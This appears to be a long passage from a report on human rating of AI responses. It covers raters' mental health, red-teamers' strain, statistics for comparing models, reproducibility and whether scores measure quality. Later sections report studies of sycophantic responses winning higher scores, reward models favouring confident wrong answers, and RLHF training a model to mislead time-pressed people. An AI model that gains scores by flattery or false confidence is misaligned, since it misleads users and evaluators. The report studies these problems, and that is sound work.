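Surveys are better suited to measuring how common distress is. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at an international entertainment company. Because about 80 per cent took part, the results should represent that company fairly well.

On a ten-question measure of psychological distress, 24.4 per cent of the moderators scored in the moderate-to-severe range and another 24.4 per cent in the healthy range. The moderate-to-severe share was 34.6 per cent in an earlier online survey by the same two researchers, and 17.2 per cent in a study of students by other researchers.

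Spence and DeMarco also measured *secondary trauma*, meaning symptoms, such as intrusive thoughts, that come from exposure to other people's suffering. The table compares moderators who often saw content they found distressing with those who saw it less than once a month. The figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, location and time in the job.

| Exposure to distressing content | Distress, 0 to 40 | Secondary trauma, 17 to 85 |
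|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4.7 points higher | 8.9 points higher |
| Weekly or monthly | 0.2 points higher | 0.2 points higher |

Nearly all the difference in scores is between daily exposure and all other levels of exposure. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but the scores don't rise steadily with exposure. The pattern would be useful for setting limits, although the estimates are imprecise. The gap of 4.7 points, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.3.

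The direction of causation is also uncertain. Moderators reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already anxious may find more content distressing. The survey took place only once and missed everyone who had left, perhaps including the people the job had affected most. A stronger study would measure exposure from the company's task records and follow moderators from their first week until after they leave.

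Unexpectedly, half of the 89 moderators in the survey who had previously worked in customer support said their wellbeing had improved since they changed jobs. Spence and DeMarco suggest that the moderators' specially designed wellbeing service might explain this. Better pay or fewer angry customers might also explain it. Exposure to distressing content is only one of the things that determine whether a job is bearable.

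Some cases are severe. Psychiatrists at a Barcelona hospital describe a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024). But neither this case nor the survey shows how common such problems are among raters of AI responses, many of whom see only text and may rarely see anything violent.

### People who provoke harmful responses

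*Red-teamers* test an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful material. Some raters do this as part of their job, as did the former Outlier worker who had two hours to make a model misbehave. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that red-teaming carries a risk that moderation doesn't, because red-teamers help create the abuse instead of only viewing what others have made. To do so, they may spend hours imagining how an abuser or a white supremacist would talk.

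Pendse and colleagues collected no new data and argue largely by comparison with other work. The most relevant comparison is with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she answered questions wrongly. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. Participants who communicated with her only through text showed weaker signs of stress.

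That result makes it plausible that knowing a chatbot is a machine doesn't fully protect the tester from stress. It doesn't show that the stress lasts. The comparisons Pendse and colleagues make with soldiers who have killed people and with slaughterhouse workers seem much less relevant.

Pendse and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others in which red-teamers reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. Participants in Anthropic's red-teaming study, however, mostly felt positive about the task. Differences in the people, the topics or the length of the work may explain the contrast. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects, so nobody can yet say which experience is more typical.

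### How distress could affect the scores

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain might change what raters prefer, as well as how carefully they read. They hypothesise that distressed raters will favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional agreement over those that move sooner to practical help.

Suppose raters would normally choose the comforting response half the time, but strain raises this to 65 per cent. If a fifth of judgements come from raters under strain, the overall share rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 percentage points, to 53 per cent. Averaging does not remove errors that raters share, so this shift would remain, and training could enlarge it.

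Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as an illustration and have no data from raters. A developer might also have deliberately made its chatbot very comforting. To test the idea, a developer would need to know what each rater had read recently and check whether that rater's preferences changed as the share of distressing prompts rose. If the change appeared on emotional prompts but not on others, such as questions about spreadsheets, the hypothesis would look stronger.

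### From Kenya to the American courts

The best-known account of harm in AI work is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation of workers at Sama, an outsourcing company. According to Ryan, they labelled text examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter it out. They did not score ChatGPT's responses, so their experience is evidence about a different job from the one most raters do.

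Sama also employed moderators for Facebook in Nairobi, and their legal cases are separate from the ChatGPT work. Ryan cites a December 2024 report in The Guardian that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD and were suing. This figure can't be used to estimate the rate of PTSD among all moderators, because people who sue over psychological harm are more likely than their colleagues to have suffered it.

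Kenyan workers have since organised. The Data Labelers Association, based in Nairobi, had 800 members in October 2025, when it was preparing a code of conduct for labelling platforms. Kanyugi is its vice-president. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography and then work a second job, posing as various characters in sexual chats with strangers. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Asia describes developing insomnia, PTSD and sexual problems that damaged his marriage. The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements.

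In the United States, workers have brought several cases against Scale AI. According to Dawn, they accuse the company of failing to pay them, treating employees as contractors, and exposing them to traumatising content without adequate safeguards. Some plaintiffs said they had to talk to a chatbot about suicide, poisoning and murder. That work is much closer to rating than the Kenyan labelling was. The cases were still in progress in October 2025, and Scale AI declined to discuss them.

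Moderators have already had some success with legal claims. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court that found a moderator's mental health condition to be work-related, and an American case that Meta settled. The Spanish ruling is more informative, because a company can settle without admitting that it caused harm. But a ruling about one moderator doesn't decide whether a rater's contract, tasks and symptoms would meet the same standard.

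### Protections on paper and in practice

The table compares the protections companies say they provide with workers' accounts. Scale AI's statements come from Dawn. Statements by TaskUs, an outsourcing company, come from *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025). Meta's statements come from *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026).

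| Protection | Companies' statements | Workers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and consent | Scale AI always warns workers about sensitive topics. TaskUs explains the work to applicants and asks for their consent. | Plaintiffs say Scale AI's safeguards were inadequate. |
| Refusal | Scale AI's workers can stop a task whenever they choose. | On some Outlier projects, a task that ran out of time paid nothing. |
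| Limits on exposure | Meta's moderators can blur images or remove the colour. | Moderators say these tools make accurate work harder. |
| Counselling | Scale AI offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. TaskUs gives paid time for sessions. | Kanyugi says labellers got no support. Moderators in Ryan's sources say help was minimal and ended with the job. |

Most of these accounts come from different companies, so they don't directly contradict each other. The disagreement over Scale AI is more direct, but both sides could be right about the facts. The company may warn workers and let them stop, and a worker who needs the money may carry on anyway.

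#### Warnings and the right to stop

Warnings don't seem to make disturbing material easier to take. In 2023 Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined the results of earlier experiments on content warnings. They found that people who were warned felt more anxious beforehand, and that the material then affected them about as much as it affected people who weren't warned. Warnings are therefore useful mainly because they let people decline the material.

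The right to decline a disturbing task only works if raters aren't penalized for using it. If a task pays $10 on completion, a rater who stops halfway through a graphic conversation loses that $10. If refusals also lower a rater's quality rating or lead to fewer tasks, the penalty continues after that task. A vendor could pay for the time already spent and leave refusals out of its performance records. It could then publish how often raters refuse, since a refusal rate near zero on very disturbing tasks would suggest that raters don't feel free to refuse.

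#### Less exposure and more variety

Spence and DeMarco's results support keeping people away from distressing content on most days, if exposure causes the distress. They recommend mandatory breaks and rotating people between types of content, but did not test either.

Rotation reduces one person's exposure by increasing somebody else's. Suppose five people each spend one day a week on violent material instead of one person doing it every day. On Spence and DeMarco's figures, the one daily worker would score 4.7 points higher for distress, while the five weekly workers would score about 0.2 points higher each, or 1 point in total. Rotation would then clearly reduce total distress. But the survey is too imprecise to rule out that distress rises in proportion to exposure, in which case rotation would only share the same harm more evenly.

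Pendse and colleagues also recommend variety, citing advice to give social workers a mix of cases so that the work doesn't become rote. But if strain does carry over from one task to another, a rater who moves from abuse reports to ordinary chatbot responses may need time in between.

There is less evidence that changing how the material looks helps. Lewitzka and colleagues asked 309 people to act as moderators and judge 32 images, most of them disturbing. Participants were randomly assigned to see the images unchanged, blurred or in shades of grey. Anxiety rose and mood worsened by similar amounts in all three groups. Afterwards, participants read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. Neither blurring the images nor showing them in grey significantly reduced these memories.

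In a second experiment, 365 people chose how to view the images, and those who chose blurred or grey ones did no better on mood or anxiety. In the first experiment, people who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which might explain the lack of benefit. Both experiments were short, so they can't show whether the alterations help over months. They also tested pictures, not text. With text, an LLM could summarise a violent response for a rater, but the rater would then be judging the summary instead of what a user would see.

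#### Counselling

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the wellbeing service had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but their distress and general wellbeing were not significantly better. The survey can't show that the service caused the lower trauma, because people who seek help may differ from those who don't. Sixty-one per cent of participants said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40 per cent thought it had improved their mental health.

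Savio and colleagues, who all worked for TaskUs, followed 311 of the company's moderators who were offered training in coping with stress. Only 131 moderators had scores for all three points in the study, the last an average of about 11 months after the first. Their secondary traumatic stress did not change significantly, going from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, while their burnout rose slightly, from 16.9 to 18.0.

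Savio and colleagues see the stable stress scores as a sign that the programme may protect people, but without a comparison group, we can't know whether the scores would have stayed stable without it. There were also 180 people without a third score. Based on the published averages, their secondary stress had started at about 21.8, compared with 20.2 for those who had one. Some had joined too late for a third survey, but others may have left because they were struggling.

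TaskUs also screens applicants for resilience, so its results may not apply to unscreened freelance raters. Savio and colleagues argue that withholding support from a control group would be unethical. A vendor could still compare two programmes, or introduce a new one site by site in random order while keeping existing support everywhere.

*AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content for AI safety, recommends that support be tailored to the individual and promoted by managers at every level. Raters on short contracts would also need access to this support after a project ends, because nightmares can continue after the work stops.

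#### Freedom to talk

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 31 per cent of moderators had at least some concern about whether the counselling service was confidential, and these moderators reported more distress and secondary trauma than the others. The concern may have kept them from speaking openly, or their distress may have made them worry more about who would find out. An outside counsellor who reports nothing to the vendor would help in either case.

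Confidentiality agreements can make raters afraid to talk to anyone about their work. Pendse and colleagues note that these agreements usually cover the flaws red-teamers discover but may not cover how the work made them feel. They suggest that red-teamers from different companies could meet to talk about their experiences, as actors do after playing disturbing roles. Actors also use *de-roling*, exercises for separating themselves from a character. Neither practice has been tested on red-teamers, but talking with colleagues costs little and is unlikely to do harm if attendance is voluntary and nobody has to describe graphic details.

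Raters shouldn't have to guess what "may not cover" means when they could lose their jobs for guessing wrong. A vendor can prevent this by stating in the contract that raters may discuss the effects of the work with doctors, family, colleagues and unions, as long as they don't reveal users' data or the client's secrets.

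## From individual scores to a comparison of models

A finished rating project produces a table in which each row lists one score and the prompt, model and rater it came from. To claim that model A is better than model B, researchers have to summarise each model's scores and then judge whether the difference between the summaries could be due to chance. Either step can leave them more confident in the claim than the scores justify.

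### Choosing a summary

Suppose raters give half of model A's responses a 5 and the other half a 2, and give 60 per cent of model B's responses a 4 and the rest a 2.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.5 | 3.2 | A |
| Share scoring 4 or more | 50% | 60% | B |
| Share scoring 5 | 50% | 0% | A |
| Share scoring 2 | 50% | 40% | B |
| Higher score when one response from each is drawn at random | 50% | 30% | A |

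In the last row, the other 20 per cent of draws are ties. All these figures are correct, but they suit different uses. A pharmacy that shows customers a single answer would probably choose B, which gives poor answers less often, while a copywriter who asks for ten slogans and keeps the best would choose A.

Averaging the scores counts the difference between a 4 and a 5 as half the difference between a 2 and a 4. If the real difference between a 4 and a 5 is less than a fifth of that between a 2 and a 4, B should rank higher.

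A developer that calculates all five summaries and publishes the one most favorable to its own model will often be able to report that its model won. Choosing the summary before anyone sees the scores prevents this.

### Ordinal regression

*Ordinal regression* compares models without assuming equal steps between scores. The usual version, the cumulative link model, works with the odds of scoring above each point on the scale:

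log (chance of scoring above k ÷ chance of scoring k or below) = quality − severity − threshold for k

The proportional-odds model resembles the Rasch model used to correct for severity, but it compares all the scores at or above a given point with all those below it, while the Rasch model compares each score only with the one just below. If A's quality is 0.69 higher than B's on the log-odds scale, A's odds of getting any given score or higher are twice B's. A rater who would give 4 or more to half of B's responses would therefore give 4 or more to two-thirds of A's, and a rater who would give a 5 to 20 per cent of B's would give a 5 to a third of A's. The proportional-odds model uses only the order of the scores, so renumbering the 5 as a 7 would not change these results.

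*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used the method to compare language models that write statements meant to win broad agreement. On one set of questions, the difference between two versions of the model was 0.26, so the better version had about 1.3 times the odds of a higher agreement score. If the weaker version had a 50 per cent chance of scoring above a given point on the scale, the better version would have a 56 per cent chance. The regression also allowed the advantage to vary between participants and between questions.

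Ordinal regression doesn't solve the problem shown in the table. The standard version gives a model one advantage that applies at every point on the scale, but B is ahead at "4 or more" and A is ahead at 5. The regression would rank A first and hide B's lead at "4 or more". Researchers should therefore publish the share of responses at each score, whichever method they use.

In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) argue for ordinal regression. They warn that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced can create false differences, hide real ones or reverse the order of two groups. They reviewed 94 papers on human–computer interaction and counted 155 uses of t-tests and analysis of variance, which assume even spacing, and ten uses of cumulative link models.

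Some tests reputed to avoid the assumption that scores are equally spaced still make it. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Syiem and Velloso counted 61 times, subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences, so it treats the gap between 5 and 4 as equal to the gap between 2 and 1. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), which compares chatbots' answers with human therapists' answers, has the same weakness. It uses a cumulative link model, but applies it to the difference between two ratings, from −4 to 4.

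In many projects the choice of method will matter little. According to *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, linear and ordinal models should give similar results when scores are not lopsided and few are at either end of the scale. SummEval's fluency scores don't meet these conditions because they are bunched at the top.

### How uncertain the gap is

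Suppose models A and B each answer 100 prompts, and three raters score all 200 responses. Subtracting B's score from A's for each rater and prompt gives 300 differences, and their average is 0.25 in A's favour. Severity has already dropped out, because a strict rater is strict with both models. The differences still vary for three reasons:

- *Item variance*: A's advantage changes from prompt to prompt. It may write better cover letters but worse proofs.
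- *Rater variance*: some raters like A's style more than others do.
- *Residual variance*: everything else, including slips and one rater's reaction to one particular answer.

When every rater scores both models on every item, the uncertainty in the average gap is:

variance of the average gap = item variance ÷ items + rater variance ÷ raters + residual variance ÷ (items × raters)

If the three variances are 0.60, 0.04 and 1.00, the total is 0.006 + 0.013 + 0.003, or about 0.023. Its square root, 0.15, is the *standard error*, which is how far the measured gap would typically be from the true one. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap, from −0.05 to 0.55. This range includes zero, so the two models could be equally good.

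A researcher who treats the 300 differences as independent adds the variances to get 1.64, divides by 300 and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.07. The interval runs from 0.11 to 0.39, and A seems clearly better. The *p-value*, the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equal, is 0.0007 by this calculation and about 0.10 by the correct one.

The calculation that treats the scores as independent is wrong because the same three raters supply all of them. If one rater loves A's style, that taste raises 100 of the differences, and the calculation counts it as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Rater variance is by far the smallest of the three variances, but it contributes more than half of the total uncertainty because it is divided by only three, the number of raters. With three raters, adding prompts cannot bring the standard error below 0.12.

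The answer also depends on how broad the claim is. If researchers claim only that these three people preferred A, they can drop the rater term, which lowers the standard error to 0.10 and makes the gap of 0.25 fairly convincing. But most published claims are about raters or users in general, so they need the rater term. Three raters are also too few to estimate rater variance well, so even the interval from −0.05 to 0.55 is probably too narrow.

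Chatbots also answer the same prompt differently each time. If each model writes one response per prompt, this variation counts as item variance, and hiring more raters to read the same responses won't reduce it.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to measure the effect of ignoring repeated raters. In one of their datasets, 123 people each judged the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated a model A that labels conversations as people do and a model B with 30 per cent of its labels randomly altered, so A should win. They then repeatedly drew random samples of conversations and raters and checked how reliably A beat B.

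With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a comparison of accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every conversation, and 0.045 when it kept track of who had rated what. In a second dataset, of social media comments that the same raters had judged in batches of 20, keeping track of raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500. The fivefold increase is rough, because the simulation tested nothing between 1,000 and 2,500 ratings.

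These simulated models label responses as raters do, rather than writing responses for raters to score, so the figures don't carry over directly to ordinary chatbot comparisons. The effect could well be larger there, because the first result used 40 raters per conversation, and a project with only three is much less likely to average out individual tastes.

### Dividing a fixed budget between items and raters

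A developer who can pay for 300 score differences can divide them in many ways. The table uses the same three variances as before.

| Who scores what | Items | Raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater scores every item | 100 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Every rater scores every item | 50 | 6 | 0.15 |
| One rater scores everything | 300 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Raters share out the items | 300 | 3 | 0.14 |
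| Raters share out the items | 300 | 6 | 0.11 |
| Raters share out the items | 300 | 30 | 0.08 |

The best designs have many items and many raters, but only one rater per item. The 30 raters each compare the two models on ten prompts, so no rater's taste has much effect on the result and no money is spent on scoring the same response twice. Wong and Paritosh showed that averaging several raters' scores makes the score of each response more reliable, but a comparison of two models only requires a reliable estimate of the overall gap between them.

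Dividing the items among more raters means the developer has to train 30 people instead of three. The developer also can't measure agreement if no two raters score the same response, but giving a small part of the items to several raters solves this problem.

Evidence from machine translation supports spreading ratings over more items instead of rating each item twice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly 140,000 ratings from 13 professional translators, three of whom rated each document. The researchers sampled from these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, then checked how often the results of a second study agreed with every significant difference found in the first. For the same total number of ratings, rankings were consistently more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many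 documents were rated twice.

Riley and colleagues also recommend that the same rater score every system's translation of a document. For English into German, this made the rankings roughly twice as stable as assigning translations freely. Adjusting for each rater's average and spread also helped, but mostly in studies that had not followed this advice. Two limits matter when applying the result to chatbots, because the raters were experts who knew the task well and a stable ranking can still be wrong.

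Other simulations suggest using more raters per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even five to ten ratings per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, one common measure needed at least 25 raters per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough on at least one measure in each of five datasets, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. Neither simulation accounted for one person rating many items, so both probably underestimate the number of ratings needed.

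The simulations conflict with the translation study mainly because the researchers were asking different questions. In the simulations, a model does well if it reproduces the spread of human opinion on each item, for example by predicting that 70 per cent of people would call a comment offensive. Three raters are too few to establish that figure. The translation researchers only needed to find out which system was better on average.

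Homan and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own results. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to human opinion, extra items helped more than extra raters, because a small change in an item's average rarely changes which model is closer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons, new items can help more than repeated ratings if the budget is large enough.

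### Whether published evaluations were large enough

A *power analysis* estimates, before a study begins, how much data the study will need to detect a gap of a given size. With the variances used above, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.25 requires a standard error of about 0.09. Ten raters who all score every prompt would need about 180 prompts, which means 1,800 score differences. Thirty raters who divide the prompts among themselves would need about 240 prompts, which means 240 differences. Three raters could not reach that standard error however many prompts they scored.

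Few researchers seem to do this calculation. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts, and found that power analysis and statements of statistical confidence were very rare. Homan and colleagues chose datasets because they had several responses per item, and concluded that even these had too few for reliable comparisons.

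For many other evaluations, readers can't attempt the calculation. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for published human evaluations that other laboratories could repeat. Of 116 papers, 59 were unclear about the number of raters and 37 about what kind of people the raters were.

### Repeating published evaluations

That search was part of ReproHum, a project in which laboratories in several countries repeat human evaluations from research on language technology. The team began with 177 papers and removed unsuitable ones, including those whose evaluations needed doctors or would have cost more than $2,000 in rater payments. Fewer than 5 per cent of the remaining 116 gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the work.

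The researchers therefore wrote to the authors. Only 39 per cent replied, and many no longer had the files, often because the student who ran the evaluation had left. That left 15 papers with enough detail. The researchers chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws or errors in five. They then changed their plan, and now correct and standardise each experiment before two laboratories run it.

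*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports results from eight repeats. The last column counts the pairs of systems ranked in the same order as in the original study. Some of the "systems" are human writers.

| What raters judged | Raters in the original | Raters in each repeat | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
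| Errors in definitions of scientific terms | 2 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7 | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a restyled sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 4 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether a paraphrase kept its meaning | Unknown | 120 | 6 of 6, twice |

Overall, 29 of 41 pairs kept their order, compared with about half expected by chance. That is a modest result, and it varied greatly between experiments. In the paraphrase study, the best system scored 58 in the original and 57 in both repeats, on a scale from −100 to 100. In the study of restyled sentences, the best system scored 90 out of 100 in the original but came last in the repeat with 46.

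The readability study shows that a comparison can hold even when the scores change. With new raters, who were probably stricter, all three averages fell by between 0.57 and 0.94 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but their order stayed the same.

A failed repeat doesn't prove the original study wrong, because the repeat is also subject to error. If system A's true advantage over system B is 0.10 and each study has a standard error of 0.15, each has about a 75 per cent chance of putting A ahead, and two sound studies will rank the systems in opposite orders 38 per cent of the time. The two repeats of the summary-quality study may be an example. The original study found a gap of 0.19 between the two systems' average ranks, and the repeats found gaps of 0.06 in the same direction and 0.03 in the opposite direction.

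Belz and colleagues also compared all 26 experiments repeated between 2023 and 2025. Scores tended to be closer to the original when there were more raters, fewer possible answers and simpler judgements. The two worst matches came from asking people to count things in a text. These features often occurred together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Some of the closest repeats came from a study with only three raters and a scale from 0 to 2. *QRA++* (2025), which sets out ways to measure how close a repeat came, notes that repeated evaluations rarely produce the same scores, even when a computer calculates them.

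In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) tried using LLM judges to decide which of two contradictory repeats of a human evaluation to believe. In one of their three cases, raters ranked three sets of explanations for verdicts on political claims. The set that came first in the original and in one repeat came last in the other repeat. Three groups of LLM judges all agreed with the original, and Huidrom and Belz concluded that the repeat that ranked this set last was probably the outlier.

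That is reasonable as a hint, but the three groups of LLM judges are weaker evidence than three independent votes. Two of the groups shared two of their three models, and there are only six ways to rank three systems, so two rankings will match by chance fairly often. A third human repeat with many more raters would be a better test.

### What a reader needs to check the claim

Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers against 20 points that a human evaluation could report, and expected most studies to cover 15 or 16. Only about half included the guidelines given to raters, even though a paper got credit for any information at all. The figures are approximate, because the people coding the papers agreed with the lead researchers on only 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions (kappa 0.51).

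A reader who wants to check that model A beat model B needs at least the following.

| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The rating scale, with the wording of every anchor | See what a 4 meant and whether scores had room to rise |
| The full instructions and any scored examples | Judge which qualities raters were told to reward or ignore |
| The number of raters, and how the project recruited and trained them | Judge whose opinion the scores represent and how far the claim extends |
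| The number of items, the scores per item and the items per rater | Work out a realistic standard error |
| The order of the responses and how raters were assigned | Check whether drift or a strict panel could have favoured one model |
| Agreement between raters, with the exact statistic and its weights | Compare it with other studies that used the same statistic |
| The individual scores, with a code for each rater | Recalculate everything, including summaries the authors left out |

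The individual scores are the most useful item on the list, because they let readers correct mistakes in the analysis. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce an earlier result on the fluency of machine-written text. They had neither the original participants' individual responses nor access to the same pool of people, which made it harder to find out why.

Publishing scores by rater could let a vendor find and drop people who disagree with the majority. Each rater should therefore have a random code, and the file shouldn't include ages, locations or working hours unless the analysis needs them. The code still shows which scores came from the same person. Without it, readers can't tell whether 300 score differences came from three people or 300, and so whether the standard error should be 0.15 or 0.07.

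## Whether the scores measure the quality of a model

Scores can be reliable but not valid, meaning that raters agree closely and use the scale consistently for months but are still wrong about the model. For example, if a chatbot confidently states a wrong date and nobody checks it, every rater may give the answer a 5, and do so again a month later.

### What a high score stands for

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice to give before moving out. The answer is *correct* if it matches the law and the contract. It is *useful* if it helps the tenant leave on time without paying extra rent. It makes a good *impression* if a stranger finds it clear and sensible.

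Paid raters usually didn't ask the question and won't act on the answer, and they may never see the contract. They can directly judge the impression a response makes, but they have to look things up to judge whether it is correct, and they mostly have to guess whether it is useful.

People's impressions can be a poor guide to what works. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a single-level one. The paper also cites psychological research showing that people tend to believe text that is easy to read. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used rating scales to judge whether answers were factually correct and complete. A chatbot could match a doctor on such a scale partly because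 it writes fluently.

### Confidence, length and flattery

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, from 2023, describes an early experiment on whether a confident tone affects the errors raters notice. The researchers told chatbots to answer cautiously or authoritatively and hid these instructions from the crowd workers who marked errors. For each type of error, the researchers also checked 300 responses themselves. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in authoritative responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and its overall score, but this is weaker evidence because good answers may sound more certain.

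The length of an answer can also make its errors harder to notice. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people decided whether to accept answers from a language model. The table gives the estimated chance that a person would reject a wrong answer.

| Length of the wrong answer | Chance of rejecting it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% |

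People accepted correct answers 71 to 81 per cent of the time. The intervals are wide, so the exact figures may not be accurate. If they are, and two models each gave 20 wrong answers, raters would catch about 11 from the model that wrote medium-length answers and only six from the one that wrote long answers.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users gave sycophantic responses higher scores for quality and were more willing to use them again. The same users also became more confident in their opinions and thought more highly of their own intelligence. Flattery mainly affects the person being flattered, so it should have less effect on a paid rater who is reading somebody else's conversation.

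But outsiders can fail to notice that a chatbot is taking the user's side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Ninety-four American adults each read one post with its three replies and looked for several behaviours, including *endorsement*, meaning agreement with the writer's account of why something happened or who was in the wrong.

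Two raters with clinical training both marked 30 instances of endorsement in these replies. The majority of lay raters caught 18 of them. Lay raters rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4 on average. According to two LLM judges that scored a much larger set of replies, the friend agreed with the writer's explanation of events more often than the therapist did, by 13 percentage points.

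Thirty instances is a small sample, and the trained raters agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement (kappa 0.40). Endorsement can also be the right response to someone who has been treated badly, so the equal helpfulness scores aren't necessarily a mistake. But they mean that a developer can't use helpfulness scores to find out how often its model takes the user's side. It has to ask raters about that directly, preferably raters trained to notice it.

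### Training on what persuades raters

Suppose raters give a 2 to any response in which they notice an error and a 4.5 to every other response. They notice half the errors in plainly worded responses but only a quarter of those in confidently worded ones.

| Style | Responses with an error | Share of errors noticed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 50% | 4.25 |
| Plain | 10% | 50% | 4.38 |
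| Confident | 20% | 25% | 4.38 |
| Confident | 40% | 25% | 4.25 |

A confident tone raises the score as much as halving the number of errors. A model can probably change its tone more easily than it can learn thousands of facts, so training on these scores may well change the tone first. The first and last rows have the same average, so a developer who watched only the score could double the error rate without noticing.

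Reward models seem to favour confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites one study in which reward models gave higher scores to otherwise identical responses when they came with a higher stated confidence. In another, they sometimes preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. The paper also argues that correcting for one such bias can push training towards another. A developer that penalises long answers might therefore get short ones that sound too certain.

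*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, found that training on human feedback made a model's answers more convincing to people with limited time, but no more correct. After this training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming problems. Developers can reduce the problem by training on checks that don't depend on what a reader notices, such as running the code.

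### Lay raters, experts and users

Medicine has the most studies with expert raters. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged AI systems' answers about health. By "reliability" they mean whether people can trust an answer, not whether scores are consistent.

| Feature of the study | Studies out of 71 |
|---|---|
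| All raters were clinicians from one specialty | 51 |
| Clinicians and other people rated together | 9 |
| Only one or two raters | 22 |
| Raters judged factual correctness | 45 |
| Raters judged how easy the answer was to understand | 27 |
| Raters judged whether the answer could cause harm | 12 |

A cardiologist is a good judge of whether a dose is right, but can only guess whether a frightened patient would understand the answer. Yang, Ko and Woo criticise studies that had clinicians score comprehensibility or empathy. They also found that "usefulness" could refer to relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study, so the same usefulness score in two papers may measure different things.

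Experts in the same field also disagree with each other. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals in each occupation compared finished work by AI models and by a human expert, without being told who had made it. A comparison took over an hour on average, and two professionals agreed 71 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

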